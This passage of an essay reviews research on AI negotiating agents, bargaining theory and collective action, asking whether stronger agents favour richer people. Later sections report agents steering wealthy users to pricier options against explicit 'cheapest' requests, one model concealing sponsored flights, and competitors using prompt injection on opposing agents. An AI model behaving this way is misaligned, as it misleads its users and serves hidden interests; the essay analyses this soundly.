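The participants were volunteers and colleagues who would see each other at work the next day, and at least one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. Half the items sold for $12 or less. No agent faced a company trying to maximize its profit. A draw decided who got Opus, which makes the result credible but means that access to the stronger model didn't depend on wealth. The gap between the two models roughly matches one on the market, where only paying subscribers get Opus.

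Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel, in which employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the market fell short of the best possible result mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their principals' preferences, and without that knowledge even a stronger negotiator can't create much value. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranking two books agreed with its principal 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

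### Strong against weak in simulated markets

Project Deal's price differences had a precedent in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models bargained over real products, from electronics to cars and houses. The seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself, for 50 products at five budget levels. The agents negotiated only the price, so in completed deals, whatever one side gained the other lost.

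The researchers measured the disadvantage using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as the weak ones, and compared the pairings on the 39 negotiations that all of them completed. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Weak buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 got 3.0 to 5.1% off and paid 1 to 2% more. Weak sellers facing it gave discounts of 11.3 to 17.4% and sold for 7 to 14% less.

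The 2% is a share of the whole price, most of which was never up for negotiation. The buyer with the weakest agent lost about half of the discount. The sellers' losses are also larger than they look. Zhu and colleagues describe them as lower earnings, but the percentages measure the fall in the average sale price, and the seller's costs didn't fall with it. If a car costs the dealer 80% of its usual price, a 14% cut in that price reduces the profit by 70%.

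The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, but changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. If this held generally, shops would gain more from better agents than shoppers would. In Project Deal, though, the buyer's and seller's models had effects of about the same size.

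Weak agents harmed their principals even when they didn't face a skilled opponent. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest out-of-budget rate, at nearly 12%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for a $1,000 iPhone when its buyer had hoped to spend $500. Other agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price.

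One result goes against the pessimistic argument. Buyers' agents bargained less hard when they had larger budgets, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A rich person whose agent knows how much she can afford might therefore do worse than a poor person. Part of the difference is automatic, because an agent with a small budget can only agree to low prices. But many agents with plenty of money accepted the first price within budget, although they were instructed to get the lowest price possible.

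These models are now very old, but newer ones also differed in how well they bargained. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested whether better reasoning would make agents bargain in much the same way, using six models available in late 2025. In one game, the seller had an item that cost 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer, which left 20 to divide. Each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents both as buyer and as seller, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly as both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer.

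In another game, one agent started with all the resources and proposed how to divide them, and both got nothing if they couldn't agree. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made proposals to GPT-4.1 mini, it kept 83.35 units on average, which Ríos and colleagues describe as clearly asymmetric. GPT-4.1 mini could refuse any offer, but refusing a bad one at the end meant getting nothing.

Some of the advantage may come from the opening offer. When a model bargained with itself, the first price strongly predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. The seller's agent also tended to open at round numbers such as 50, whatever the item had cost. Simple instructions, such as telling a weak agent to disregard the first price offered, might therefore improve its results, though a correlation doesn't show that they would.

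GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on general benchmarks but performed very differently in negotiations. So a person who pays for a model with higher general scores may not get a correspondingly better negotiator.

### Who takes the surplus

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a game in which agents could both create and claim value. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop resells it for $60. Only the shop knows whether it is likely to sell about 80 units or about 40. The two agents negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds. The payment divides the surplus between them, and the quantity determines its size, because ordering too few units loses sales and ordering too many leaves stock unsold.

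The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other side's offers. Agents playing this equilibrium would have agreed after 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98.

In the main part of the experiment, better models created more value. The companies' flagship models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible surplus, the middle tier 96.4% and the weakest tier 91.0%. The flagships also took longest to agree, and their advantage disappeared when Liang and Xu penalized each extra round. But a round takes an agent only seconds, so the delay would do very little harm in most real negotiations.

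Liang and Xu found that how the agents divided the surplus depended far more on their patience than on their capability. They set patience by telling each agent how much value it would lose with each round. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the experiment could explain, and capability for 8%. Capability mattered more for the size of the surplus, where it accounted for 66% of the explained variation, compared with 7% for patience.

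These figures can't support that conclusion, though it would be good news for people with weaker agents. In this part of the experiment each model bargained with a copy of itself, so neither side had the better agent. The four factors together also explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share and 7% of the variation in the surplus.

Another part of the same study is a direct test. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini, in both roles. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus:

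| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

Each side does better with GPT-5.2, whichever model the other side uses. The gain comes at the other side's expense, since mixed pairs created about as much value as evenly matched ones (96.8% and 96.1% of the maximum, a difference that could easily be due to chance). GPT-5.2 got more as a seller partly by holding out longer. It earned an average of $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2.

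The table also shows an arms race. If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and both upgrade, the buyer's share falls from 41.9% to 37.9%, even though the buyer has paid for a better agent. If only the seller upgrades, the buyer's share falls further, to 35.2%.

Capability predicted results much less well when the models came from different companies. Liang and Xu had the three companies' flagship models bargain with one another. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, the lowest share of the three, but averaged about 60% as a buyer, above GPT-5.2's 55%. The models' written reasoning suggests that their bargaining approaches explain these differences. Gemini opened by claiming 82 to 92% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits, and Qwen as a seller mostly responded with its costs plus a margin.

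The studies' findings on who gets the surplus conflict less than they first appear to. When both agents come from the same company, as in Project Deal and the GPT-5 pairings, the more capable model gets more of the surplus whether it is buying or selling. When they come from different companies, behavior learned in training can matter as much as capability, and a model that sells well may buy badly. Someone who upgrades to a company's more expensive model can probably expect better terms. Someone who can't afford to might do nearly as well with another company's cheaper model, but no one has published which ones bargain well.

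Patience also affects how much each side wins, and asking an agent to be patient is free. In the GPT-5 pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the seller was more patient to about 67% when the buyer was, a much larger gap than the one between the two models. But both agents in the experiment were told exactly how patient each side was, whereas a real landlord's agent doesn't have to believe a tenant's agent that claims to be in no hurry.

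### Why the losing side may not notice

Project Deal's participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

People would miss the difference because they see the price they paid, but not the price a better agent would have got. If a tenant was willing to pay $1,600 and pays $1,525, the $75 saving looks like a success. Because her agent does the haggling, she also doesn't see when it gives way too early. Anthropic could see the loss only because it had run the same market several times with different models, which nobody can do with their own purchases.

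People may still have noticed a difference, though. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so 17 is compatible with a real but modest preference. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If its ends stood for the buyer and the seller, an Opus user's good deals in the two roles would have pulled the average in opposite directions. And with a median price of $12, many people may have cared more about getting something they liked than about a couple of dollars, though they might look more closely at the price of a larger purchase, such as a car.

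Random variation in prices makes small losses hard to detect, even for someone looking for them. The real market involved about five deals per person. If the price of a given item varied by about $10 from one sale to the next for reasons unrelated to the agents, a person would need more than 60 purchases, each with a reliable benchmark price, to clearly distinguish a $2.45 disadvantage from bad luck.

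### What a small edge adds up to

An edge adds up over many transactions, while luck tends to even out. With the same $10 of random variation per purchase, a buyer who makes 400 purchases at a $2.45 disadvantage can expect to lose $980, give or take about $200. She will almost certainly lose several hundred dollars, although hardly any single purchase will look bad.

The gains are easier to see for a party that makes many deals. A shop that makes $2.68 more on each of 10,000 sales earns an extra $26,800, while each customer loses only $2.68 per sale. Customers have little reason to investigate such a small loss, but the shop has a strong reason to keep its agent stronger than theirs. The invented landlord, with forty leases, is in the same position.

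An edge is also worth more to people who have more to negotiate over. A $20 monthly plan costs $240 a year. If it improved prices by 2%, roughly the gap that Zhu and colleagues found for weak buyers, it would pay for itself only for someone who negotiates more than $12,000 of purchases a year. A household that negotiates $5,000 of purchases would save $100 and be better off with the free agent, while one that negotiates $100,000 would save $2,000. Richer people would buy better agents even if everyone got the same percentage benefit, because the savings grow with spending and the subscription price is fixed. If the edge were the 12% that Anthropic measured, the plan would pay for itself at $2,000 of purchases, and many more people would have reason to buy it.

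These sums assume that people negotiate, but most shops today have fixed prices, and an agent can't haggle over a supermarket bill. The sums also assume that the advantage stays constant. A buyer who keeps dealing with the same weak counterpart might learn to do better, and a seller who overcharges too often might lose customers to a rival.

### Whether the edge shrinks as agents improve

Some disadvantages of a weak agent disappear suddenly once it reaches a certain standard. Liang and Xu's weakest tier accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, even though the instructions forbade it. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero for the flagships. Nearly all of these deals involved GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason step by step before they answer. The third model in the weakest tier does reason this way, and its rate was 2.9%. Cheap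 models have improved a great deal since, so a free AI agent today is much less likely to accept a deal that loses money.

Value creation also has a limit. Flagships already achieve 98.9% of the possible surplus in that game, so they can't improve much, and the middle tier is only 2.5 points behind.

Claiming value has no such limit, because an agent can gain whatever surplus the other side fails to keep. GPT-5-mini is one of the middle-tier models that almost never accepted a bad deal, but GPT-5.2 still took more of the surplus from it. *E-Commerce Bench (2026)*, a simulation in which 18 models ran an online business and bargained with suppliers, found the same pattern among newer models. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of its concluded negotiations with honest suppliers. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range on average, and Kimi K2.6 kept only 60%. The choice of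 model mattered about four times as much as the type of supplier, though a model's rank could change by up to thirteen places between the six supplier types.

In theory, the stronger agent's edge should eventually vanish, because two perfect negotiators would divide the surplus according to their patience, information and outside options, regardless of which agent cost more. But the agents in these experiments were far from perfect. When the supplier was much more patient than the shop, the shop should have got about 13% of the surplus in equilibrium, but it got 40%. When the shop was the patient one, it should have got 91% but got 71%. Gemini-3-Pro did best against the other flagships, yet it was also the furthest of the three from the equilibrium. It won by exploiting opponents that conceded too much, which will work as long as some agents still do.

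More computing power may not help a weaker agent catch up. When Liang and Xu varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before each move, more reasoning led to quicker agreements but didn't significantly change how the agents divided the surplus. But GPT-5.2 was bargaining with itself, so extra reasoning could still help someone who buys it when the other side doesn't.

Contracts with many terms leave more room to create value. *From Chats to Markets (2026)* tested agents on such negotiations. The agents nearly always reached a deal within about three to seven rounds, but they routinely missed trade-offs that would have made both sides better off. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3, GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and the best open-weight model scored 25.1, all far below the theoretical maximum. In deals like these, a landlord's stronger agent could well be the one that finds the two-year lease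 and the extra $40 a month it creates. The tenant would gain too, unless the agent also won the landlord the whole $40 and some of what the tenant would otherwise have had.

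## What people bring to a negotiation besides their agent

Suppose the tenant and the landlord used identical agents, with the same model and software. They still might not settle on $1,475, halfway between the most she would pay and the least the landlord would accept. The landlord may be able to wait three months for a better offer, while she has to move by Friday. The landlord has also signed hundreds of leases, compared with her two, and she may have given her agent worse instructions.

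Such differences bear on the second of the five claims, that stronger agents win more for the people they represent. If these differences matter a lot, a poor person with an excellent agent may still get bad terms, and a rich person may get good terms with little help from the agent.

### Being able to walk away

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as wasting nothing and treating parties in identical positions the same. He proved that the only settlement that meets them all is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options.

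Suppose two people have $100 to divide, and the first gets *x*. If neither gets anything without a deal, the product of their gains is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest when each gets $50. If the first person has an outside option worth $40, the product becomes (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 70. That person gets the $40 plus half of the $60 that the deal adds, and the other gets $30.

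Economists often extend Nash's formula with a number, *α*, for the share of the surplus that a party wins. A party with an outside option *b* then gets *b* + *αP*, where *P* is the total surplus. A better agent raises *α*. If the other side's agent takes 60% of the surplus, the person with the $40 option still gets $64. That agent would have to take five sixths of the surplus for each side to get $50. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, GPT-5.2 took about 65% when it sold to the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

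An outside option also reduces the amount that agents can bargain over. If the tenant finds an equally good flat for $1,450, she will no longer pay more than that for this one, and the halfway rent falls from $1,475 to $1,400. Even if the landlord's agent takes 60% of what is left, she pays only $1,410. A free agent that checks the listings every morning may therefore help her more by finding another flat than by negotiating the rent on this one.

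Nash's solution fits best when talks can collapse against the parties' will, for example because another applicant takes the flat. When leaving is a choice, a threat to leave may not be credible. Someone who would get $50 by staying has no reason to leave for $40, so in the versions of the theory that Ken Binmore and others developed in the 1980s, an alternative affects the deal only if it is worth more than $50.

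Wealth usually improves outside options. The landlord who leaves one of forty flats empty loses 2.5% of the rent, while a tenant without savings may have nowhere to sleep. Money pays for a few weeks in a hotel, or for a deposit on another flat before the tenant gets the old deposit back. But wealth can also raise the most a person will pay. If a richer tenant would pay up to $2,000 for the same flat, the halfway rent is $1,675, so she needs an agent that keeps her limit secret and doesn't bargain less hard because she can afford more. Many of the buyers' agents that Zhu and colleagues tested bargained less hard when they had larger budgets.

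### Patience and savings

Nash's solution leaves out the haggling. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled haggling as a game in which two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. A party's patience, *d*, is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one more round. If *d* is 0.90, a dollar agreed in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

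Let *x* be the share that party 1 asks for when it makes an offer, and *y* the share that party 2 asks for when it does. Party 1 has to leave party 2 just enough to make waiting pointless, which is *d₂y*, so 1 − *x* = *d₂y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *d₁x*. Solving the two equations gives

*x* = (1 − *d₂*) / (1 − *d₁d₂*).

If party 1's patience is 0.99, party 2's is 0.90, and party 1 makes the first offer, party 1 gets 0.10/0.109, or about 92%. Who goes first hardly matters, since party 1 still gets about 91% if party 2 makes the first offer. When both have a patience of 0.99, the first proposer gets barely more than half.

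In theory, delay matters even to agents that exchange offers in seconds, because as the rounds get shorter, the split comes to depend on the ratio between what each side loses by waiting. If the tenant loses ten times as large a share of the surplus to a day's delay as the landlord does, the landlord gets ten elevenths of it. Liang and Xu's agents divided the surplus much more evenly than this theory predicts.

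People with savings can generally wait longer for a deal. Someone who needs cash this week to avoid an overdraft or an expensive loan loses more from each day of talks than someone with a year's expenses in the bank. An agent can pretend to be in no hurry, but if the other side calls the bluff, the poorer person bears the consequences.

Fear of ending up with nothing also weakens a bargainer, because Nash's formula multiplies the two sides' gains in satisfaction, and an extra dollar matters more to people who have few. Suppose a rich person and a poorer one are dividing $100, and neither has an outside option. The rich person cares only about the number of dollars, while the poorer person's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth, a common assumption that makes every doubling of wealth worth the same to her. She gets about $49 if she has savings of $1,000, about $45 if she has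 $100, and only about $34 if she has $10. Her disadvantage is small unless the stakes are large compared with what she owns, so it should matter much more for a lease or an injury claim than for a used toaster.

### Repeat players

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), law professor Marc Galanter distinguished one-shotters, who go to court rarely, from repeat players, who go often. Someone injured in a car accident is typically a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. Galanter argued that better lawyers would help one-shotters but would not remove the repeat players' advantage.

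A repeat player can anticipate disputes, so it can draft the next contract to suit itself and keep the records it will need. It has specialists at hand and knows the people who run the court. It has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable. It can also spread its risk across many cases. A claimant with an even chance of winning $10,000 or nothing may sensibly accept $3,500 to avoid the risk. An insurer facing a thousand separate claims like hers can expect to pay about $5 million if it fights them all, give or take about 3%. Because that total is predictable, the insurer can hold out for a cheap settlement on each claim.

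Repeat players can also influence the rules. They can lobby for rules that favor them, settle cases that might set a bad precedent, and fight those that might set a good one. Suppose the landlord's standard lease includes a $200 cleaning fee that may not be legal. Even if one tenant's agent does its job perfectly and challenges the fee, the landlord can quietly refund her, keep the clause, and collect $7,800 from the other thirty-nine tenants.

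Galanter called his essay "speculations", and it is an argument about how courts work rather than a measurement of who wins. Repeat players and rich people also aren't always the same, since a millionaire getting divorced may be a one-shotter. But when someone is both, as the landlord is, wealth brings advantages that an equally good agent on the other side won't cancel.

Personal agents could give one-shotters some of the experience they lack. A company whose agents have negotiated thousands of leases could know which clauses landlords usually drop, and a tenant signing her second lease could benefit from that knowledge. She would still have little reason to fight for a precedent that would mostly help later tenants. Galanter suggested that one-shotters form organizations, such as tenants' unions, that can act as repeat players on their behalf.

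### Who writes the instructions

People also get different results from identical agents because they instruct them differently. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) with negotiations over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for a selling agent and another for a buying agent, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents over several rounds. A separate group of people bargained over the same car themselves.

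All participants had the same information and the same goal, because their bonus depended only on the surplus their agents won. Their results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. If instructions mattered little, delegating to AI should have made the results more alike. The wording of the instructions, converted into numbers that capture its meaning, explained 63% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 17% for the participants' own characteristics.

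Imas and colleagues call the underlying skill machine fluency. People's gender and personality helped predict their agents' results, even though the agents were never told whom they were working for. Some of the patterns were the reverse of those among people bargaining for themselves. The researchers don't single out wealth as a predictor. If machine fluency depends mainly on personality, it is a resource that many poor people have and many rich people lack, much like popularity with voters in Dahl's New Haven.

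People may also bring different amounts of practice with AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's data, the main divide was between experienced users and newcomers, rather than between users and non-users. Richer Americans are more likely to use AI, especially some paid services, so they probably get more practice. But people can practise on a free or cheap plan, so time and interest may be bigger barriers than money.

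In the Empiricrafting podcast interview *Alex Imas*, Imas links the wide spread of results to social norms. People haggling often agree to split the difference, which keeps results from becoming very lopsided. The agents generally didn't do this unless told to settle at 50/50. A weaker bargainer loses some protection when both sides delegate, at least with agents like these.

Good instructions also needn't be aggressive. Vaccaro, Curhan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held an international competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents, and then ran over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, though dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. MIT Sloan's summary of the results, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, reports that cold and ruthless agents consistently did worse than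 warm, empathetic ones. Some entrants used prompt injection, hiding commands in a message so that the other side's agent would follow them. This could be highly effective, but someone without technical knowledge would be unlikely to think of it.

All this seems to conflict with Project Deal, where telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect and the choice of model did. Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found that better models made little difference. Several things can explain this:

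- Project Deal's participants didn't write their agents' instructions from scratch. Anthropic built them from Claude's interviews, which probably brought everyone's instructions closer to the same standard and left less room for skill to show.
- Aggressiveness is only one feature of an instruction. Two people can both ask for a tough negotiator, and only one of them may explain when to make a concession and what to do if the other side stalls.
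- If Imas and colleagues upgraded buyers and sellers together, the two effects should nearly cancel out, as they did in Project Deal.

The share of variation that a factor explains also depends on how much that factor varies. Participants who write their own playbooks will produce very different ones, and the model will have a large effect in a market that mixes a company's best model with its smallest. Playbooks and models will both vary in everyday use, so neither experiment shows which matters more.

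Better design might make machine fluency less important. In the interview, Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, says he expects personal agents to call on specialist bargaining agents, so the exact wording of a request won't matter much. Imas agrees that designers could avoid the effect this way, and describes his experiment as proof that the effect can exist, not as a forecast. Whether this would narrow the gap between rich and poor depends on what the specialist costs. If it comes free with every agent, people who write poor instructions gain the most. If it comes only with a $200 plan, bargaining well would depend on paying for the plan instead of on a skill that money doesn't directly buy.

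### A capable agent can be disloyal

In the cases so far, the agent has tried to do what its principal wants. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still do so when they have access to their users' private information. They ran about 325,000 experiments in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance plans or PhD programmes. Each choice came from a fixed list of 200 options, so the prices were the same for everyone.

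The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The researchers used every combination of the five, which let them isolate the effect of each. The agents could look up these details or infer them from the user's emails. A request such as "I have a meeting in Chicago" gave no hint of income, yet 8 of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable results. The table shows the average gap between what five of the models recommended to users with strong finances and to users in financial trouble:

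| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

More capable models were no safer. Opus 4.8 had the largest effect of the 13 models. Among the three sizes of GPT-5, the gap between the prices recommended to wealthy and poorer users grew with model size, though it was smaller in the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5-nano read the financial information but barely used it. Most of the gap came from steering wealthy users towards more expensive options. Compared with an agent given no information about the user, an agent with access to the user's circumstances recommended flights that were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poorer ones. Its insurance recommendations were $172 more expensive for wealthy users and $14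 cheaper for poorer ones.

A more expensive recommendation isn't necessarily worse. The wealthy users were offered better airlines, more direct flights and insurance with lower deductibles, which real people with their incomes might want. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this, and consider an agent clearly disloyal only when the user asks for the cheapest option and the agent recommends something else because the user seems rich.

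Even when users asked for the cheapest flight, agents recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users, though the size of the gap depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, while the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8. Each recommendation was a list of five flights, so even an agent that followed the instruction perfectly would average more than the cheapest fare of $91, but it would give everyone the same list. The agents seldom mentioned that they had weighed anything other than cost. Giving a maximum price in dollars worked better than asking for the "cheapest" flight. It closed the gap almost completely for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Machine fluency can therefore save users money, since those who know to set a maximum price are much better protected.

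Hiding financial details from the agent shrank the flight gaps for capable models to $20 or less. Hiding the user's job left most of the gap in place, and for GPT-5.5 it made the insurance gap larger. When agents had the full inbox but no user profile, they still produced a flight gap, on average about a third as large as with a profile. Limiting the agent to two emails could widen the gap. Under that limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always opened the two financial emails, and its gap was $175, compared with $91 when it could read everything.

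This is one of the few findings relevant to the pessimistic argument in which wealth works against the person who has it. An extra $284 a month for insurance comes to $3,408 a year. If the more expensive plan were worth nothing extra to the user, an agent that saved 12% on every purchase it negotiated, as Opus did for buyers in Project Deal, would have to negotiate about $28,000 of purchases a year to make up the difference. The true loss is surely smaller, because better insurance is worth something. The users and lists were also invented, each test was a single request, and none of these models is among the strongest now on sale. Still, a user can't tell from an agent's score on difficult tasks how faithfully it will spend their money.

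### The companies behind the agents

The agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* recommended expensive flights without being paid to. A company that provides agents might have an interest in such recommendations if it earns commissions or sells advertising. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve. The user sees herself as the principal, but she can't easily find out who else her agent is working for.

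View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* describes a test in which models were told to treat some flights as sponsored. They recommended those flights 64.1% of the time to users who seemed to have higher incomes and 48.6% of the time to others. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the sponsorship every time. The author, a travel writer, points out that the experimenters' instructions created the conflict, so the test doesn't show that the companies' own products steer people this way. He adds that the more expensive flight is sometimes better on the route tested, New York to Mumbai.

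People may not defend themselves well even when they are suspicious. ProMarket describes research in which people who shopped with a conversational AI spent more than people who used ordinary search, even though they trusted their tool less and found the task harder. They spent more partly because the AI drew their attention to established brands, which often cost more without being better.

In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) argues that providers want to become the single point through which people shop, book travel, read the news and deal with the government. A provider in that position could charge sellers high commissions, favour its partners and use what it knows about each user to work out how much they will pay. It would also influence what people learn about politics. Google, Meta and Microsoft have a head start because they can connect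 an agent to products that people already use. Colville lists 29 such products for Google alone, including Gmail, Maps and Android.

If he is right, a few companies hold the decisive power, and rich users are customers like everyone else. The landlord's expensive agent works only as long as its provider keeps offering it on acceptable terms. A provider that served both landlord and tenant could even learn the most the tenant would pay and the least the landlord would accept, which neither would tell the other. Galanter noticed a similar problem with lawyers who represent one-shotters. They are in court every week and have working relationships there that may outlast any client. An agent provider that does business with an airline every day has more reason to please the airline than to please one passenger.

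Colville is making a forecast, and he allows that the risk is much lower if users can easily switch. Six large companies have launched personal agents since the middle of 2026, so the market is far from a monopoly. Switching to a rival is the user's outside option when she deals with her provider, and that option gets worse as her agent accumulates years of emails, preferences and passwords that a rival's agent would lack.

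Rich users could probably protect themselves more easily. They can pay for a service that doesn't depend on advertising, run an open-weight model on their own machines, or have a human adviser check the agent's larger decisions. A tenant on a free plan can do little of this, and may depend on whichever provider finds it profitable to serve her. Strong providers could therefore limit what rich people gain from their agents and still leave poorer people worse off, while much of the profit goes to the providers' shareholders.

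## Whether stronger agents help a small group organize

Landlords can also act together, for example by lobbying a city council to repeal a rent cap, and tenants can organize to keep it. The outcome affects thousands of leases at once, so it could matter more than an advantage in any single negotiation. The third of the five claims is that stronger agents help a small group organize for this kind of political dispute.

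### Olson's argument

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a common interest frequently don't act on it, though economists and political scientists had often assumed they would. Suppose a court ruling that costs $1,000 to obtain would end the invented landlord's $200 cleaning fee, which may be illegal, for all forty tenants. The tenants would gain $8,000 between them, but each would gain only $200, whether or not they helped pay for the case. So each waits for the others to pay. The landlord has the whole $8,000 at stake and can act alone.

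The problem gets worse as a group grows. Olson (2008) explains in his dictionary entry *Collective Action* that someone who acts for a group of identical people gets a tenth of the benefit if the group has ten members, and a millionth if it has a million. Members of a small group can also see what the others are doing and bargain over it. Large groups need what he calls selective incentives, which reward or punish people according to whether they contribute. American farm organizations, for instance, got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates farmers received from cooperatives. Unemployed people have no such rebate, and no workplace to picket. Olson thought collective action generally favours people who are already better off, because large firms are few and well-paid professionals have better access to selective incentives.

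In some laboratory experiments described in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people provided a shared benefit as well as small groups did, even though each person's contribution made almost no difference.

Size can also be an advantage in theory. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups competing for a prize and found that the result depends on how steeply the burden of effort rises. If a person's first hour is easy to give and her tenth is hard, many people giving one hour each can outdo a few giving ten each. Applying the model to 10 people against 90, with equally good agents and a prize that the winners must divide among themselves, gives the 90 about a 68% chance of winning if doubling someone's effort quadruples the burden of one more hour. If it only doubles that burden, the sides are even. If it raises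 the burden by about 41%, the 90 have only about a 32% chance.

Esteban and Ray add that poorer people tend to contribute time, so fights over welfare or job training involve large groups. Richer people can contribute money, so fights over taxes or tariffs involve small ones. Because a person's time is limited, each extra hour is harder to give than the last, which makes numbers an advantage. Agents could make organizing cheaper for poorer people but also weaken that advantage, because an agent's tenth hour of work costs about the same as its first. This would matter less in a fight over a rent cap than over a cash prize, because one tenant's benefit from the cap doesn't shrink when other tenants share it.

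### When organizing gets cheaper for everyone

Suppose agents cut the cost of the ruling from $1,000 to $150. Any tenant would then come out $50 ahead by paying for the whole case herself, even if the other thirty-nine contributed nothing. Olson's problem does not arise whenever one member's share of the benefit exceeds the entire cost.

A general fall in costs should therefore most help groups that couldn't organize before. Ten big landlords with $8,000 each at stake would have paid the $1,000 anyway. Large groups could gain more from ordinary agents than small groups gain from excellent ones, which is a good reason to doubt the third claim.

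But some contributions remain risky even with a strong agent. An agent can draft a complaint for a few cents, while a tenant who withholds her rent still risks eviction. The landlord can also spend more to fight the case once the tenants bring it.

### From finding allies to catching defectors

Having a more capable agent than the other side helps much more with some parts of organizing than with others. Finding allies mostly takes a competent agent. If each agent can post its principal's complaint to a shared register, nobody has to search through the 780 possible pairs among forty tenants, or the nearly 50 million among 10,000 residents. A better agent may guess faster who would join, but once a tenant's agent has found the other thirty-nine, the landlord's superior agent can't undo that. Big landlords probably know one another already, so easier searching helps them less.

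The allies then have to agree on what to ask for, and their agents need information about what each of them wants. In Anthropic's book market, a five-minute chat often didn't give agents that information. A longer conversation might help more than a better model. Larger groups are at a disadvantage here. In the model of *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a coalition of everyone has the widest range of skills but is worth less per member, because it is hard to coordinate. Within a coalition, members with stronger agents may also shift the group's position towards their own preferences.

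Relative capability matters most when a group divides its costs, because whatever one member avoids paying, another must pay. Bargaining over shares can hurt even a capable minority, since all its members have strong agents arguing for a smaller share. Olson pointed out that the member with the most at stake often pays for the rest. Once the largest landlord has hired a lobbyist, the smaller ones may see no reason to contribute. A fixed rule, such as $5 per flat, leaves nothing to bargain over, and any competent agent can apply it.

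A tenant who agrees to join a rent strike may lose her nerve, and the others know it. It helps if she puts down a deposit that she forfeits by dropping out, or signs a pledge that takes effect only if thirty others sign, because argument alone can't make her promise credible. A competent agent can draft the terms of either, provided that a court or payment service will enforce them. Wealth gives a more direct advantage here than capability, since a landlord can afford a larger deposit.

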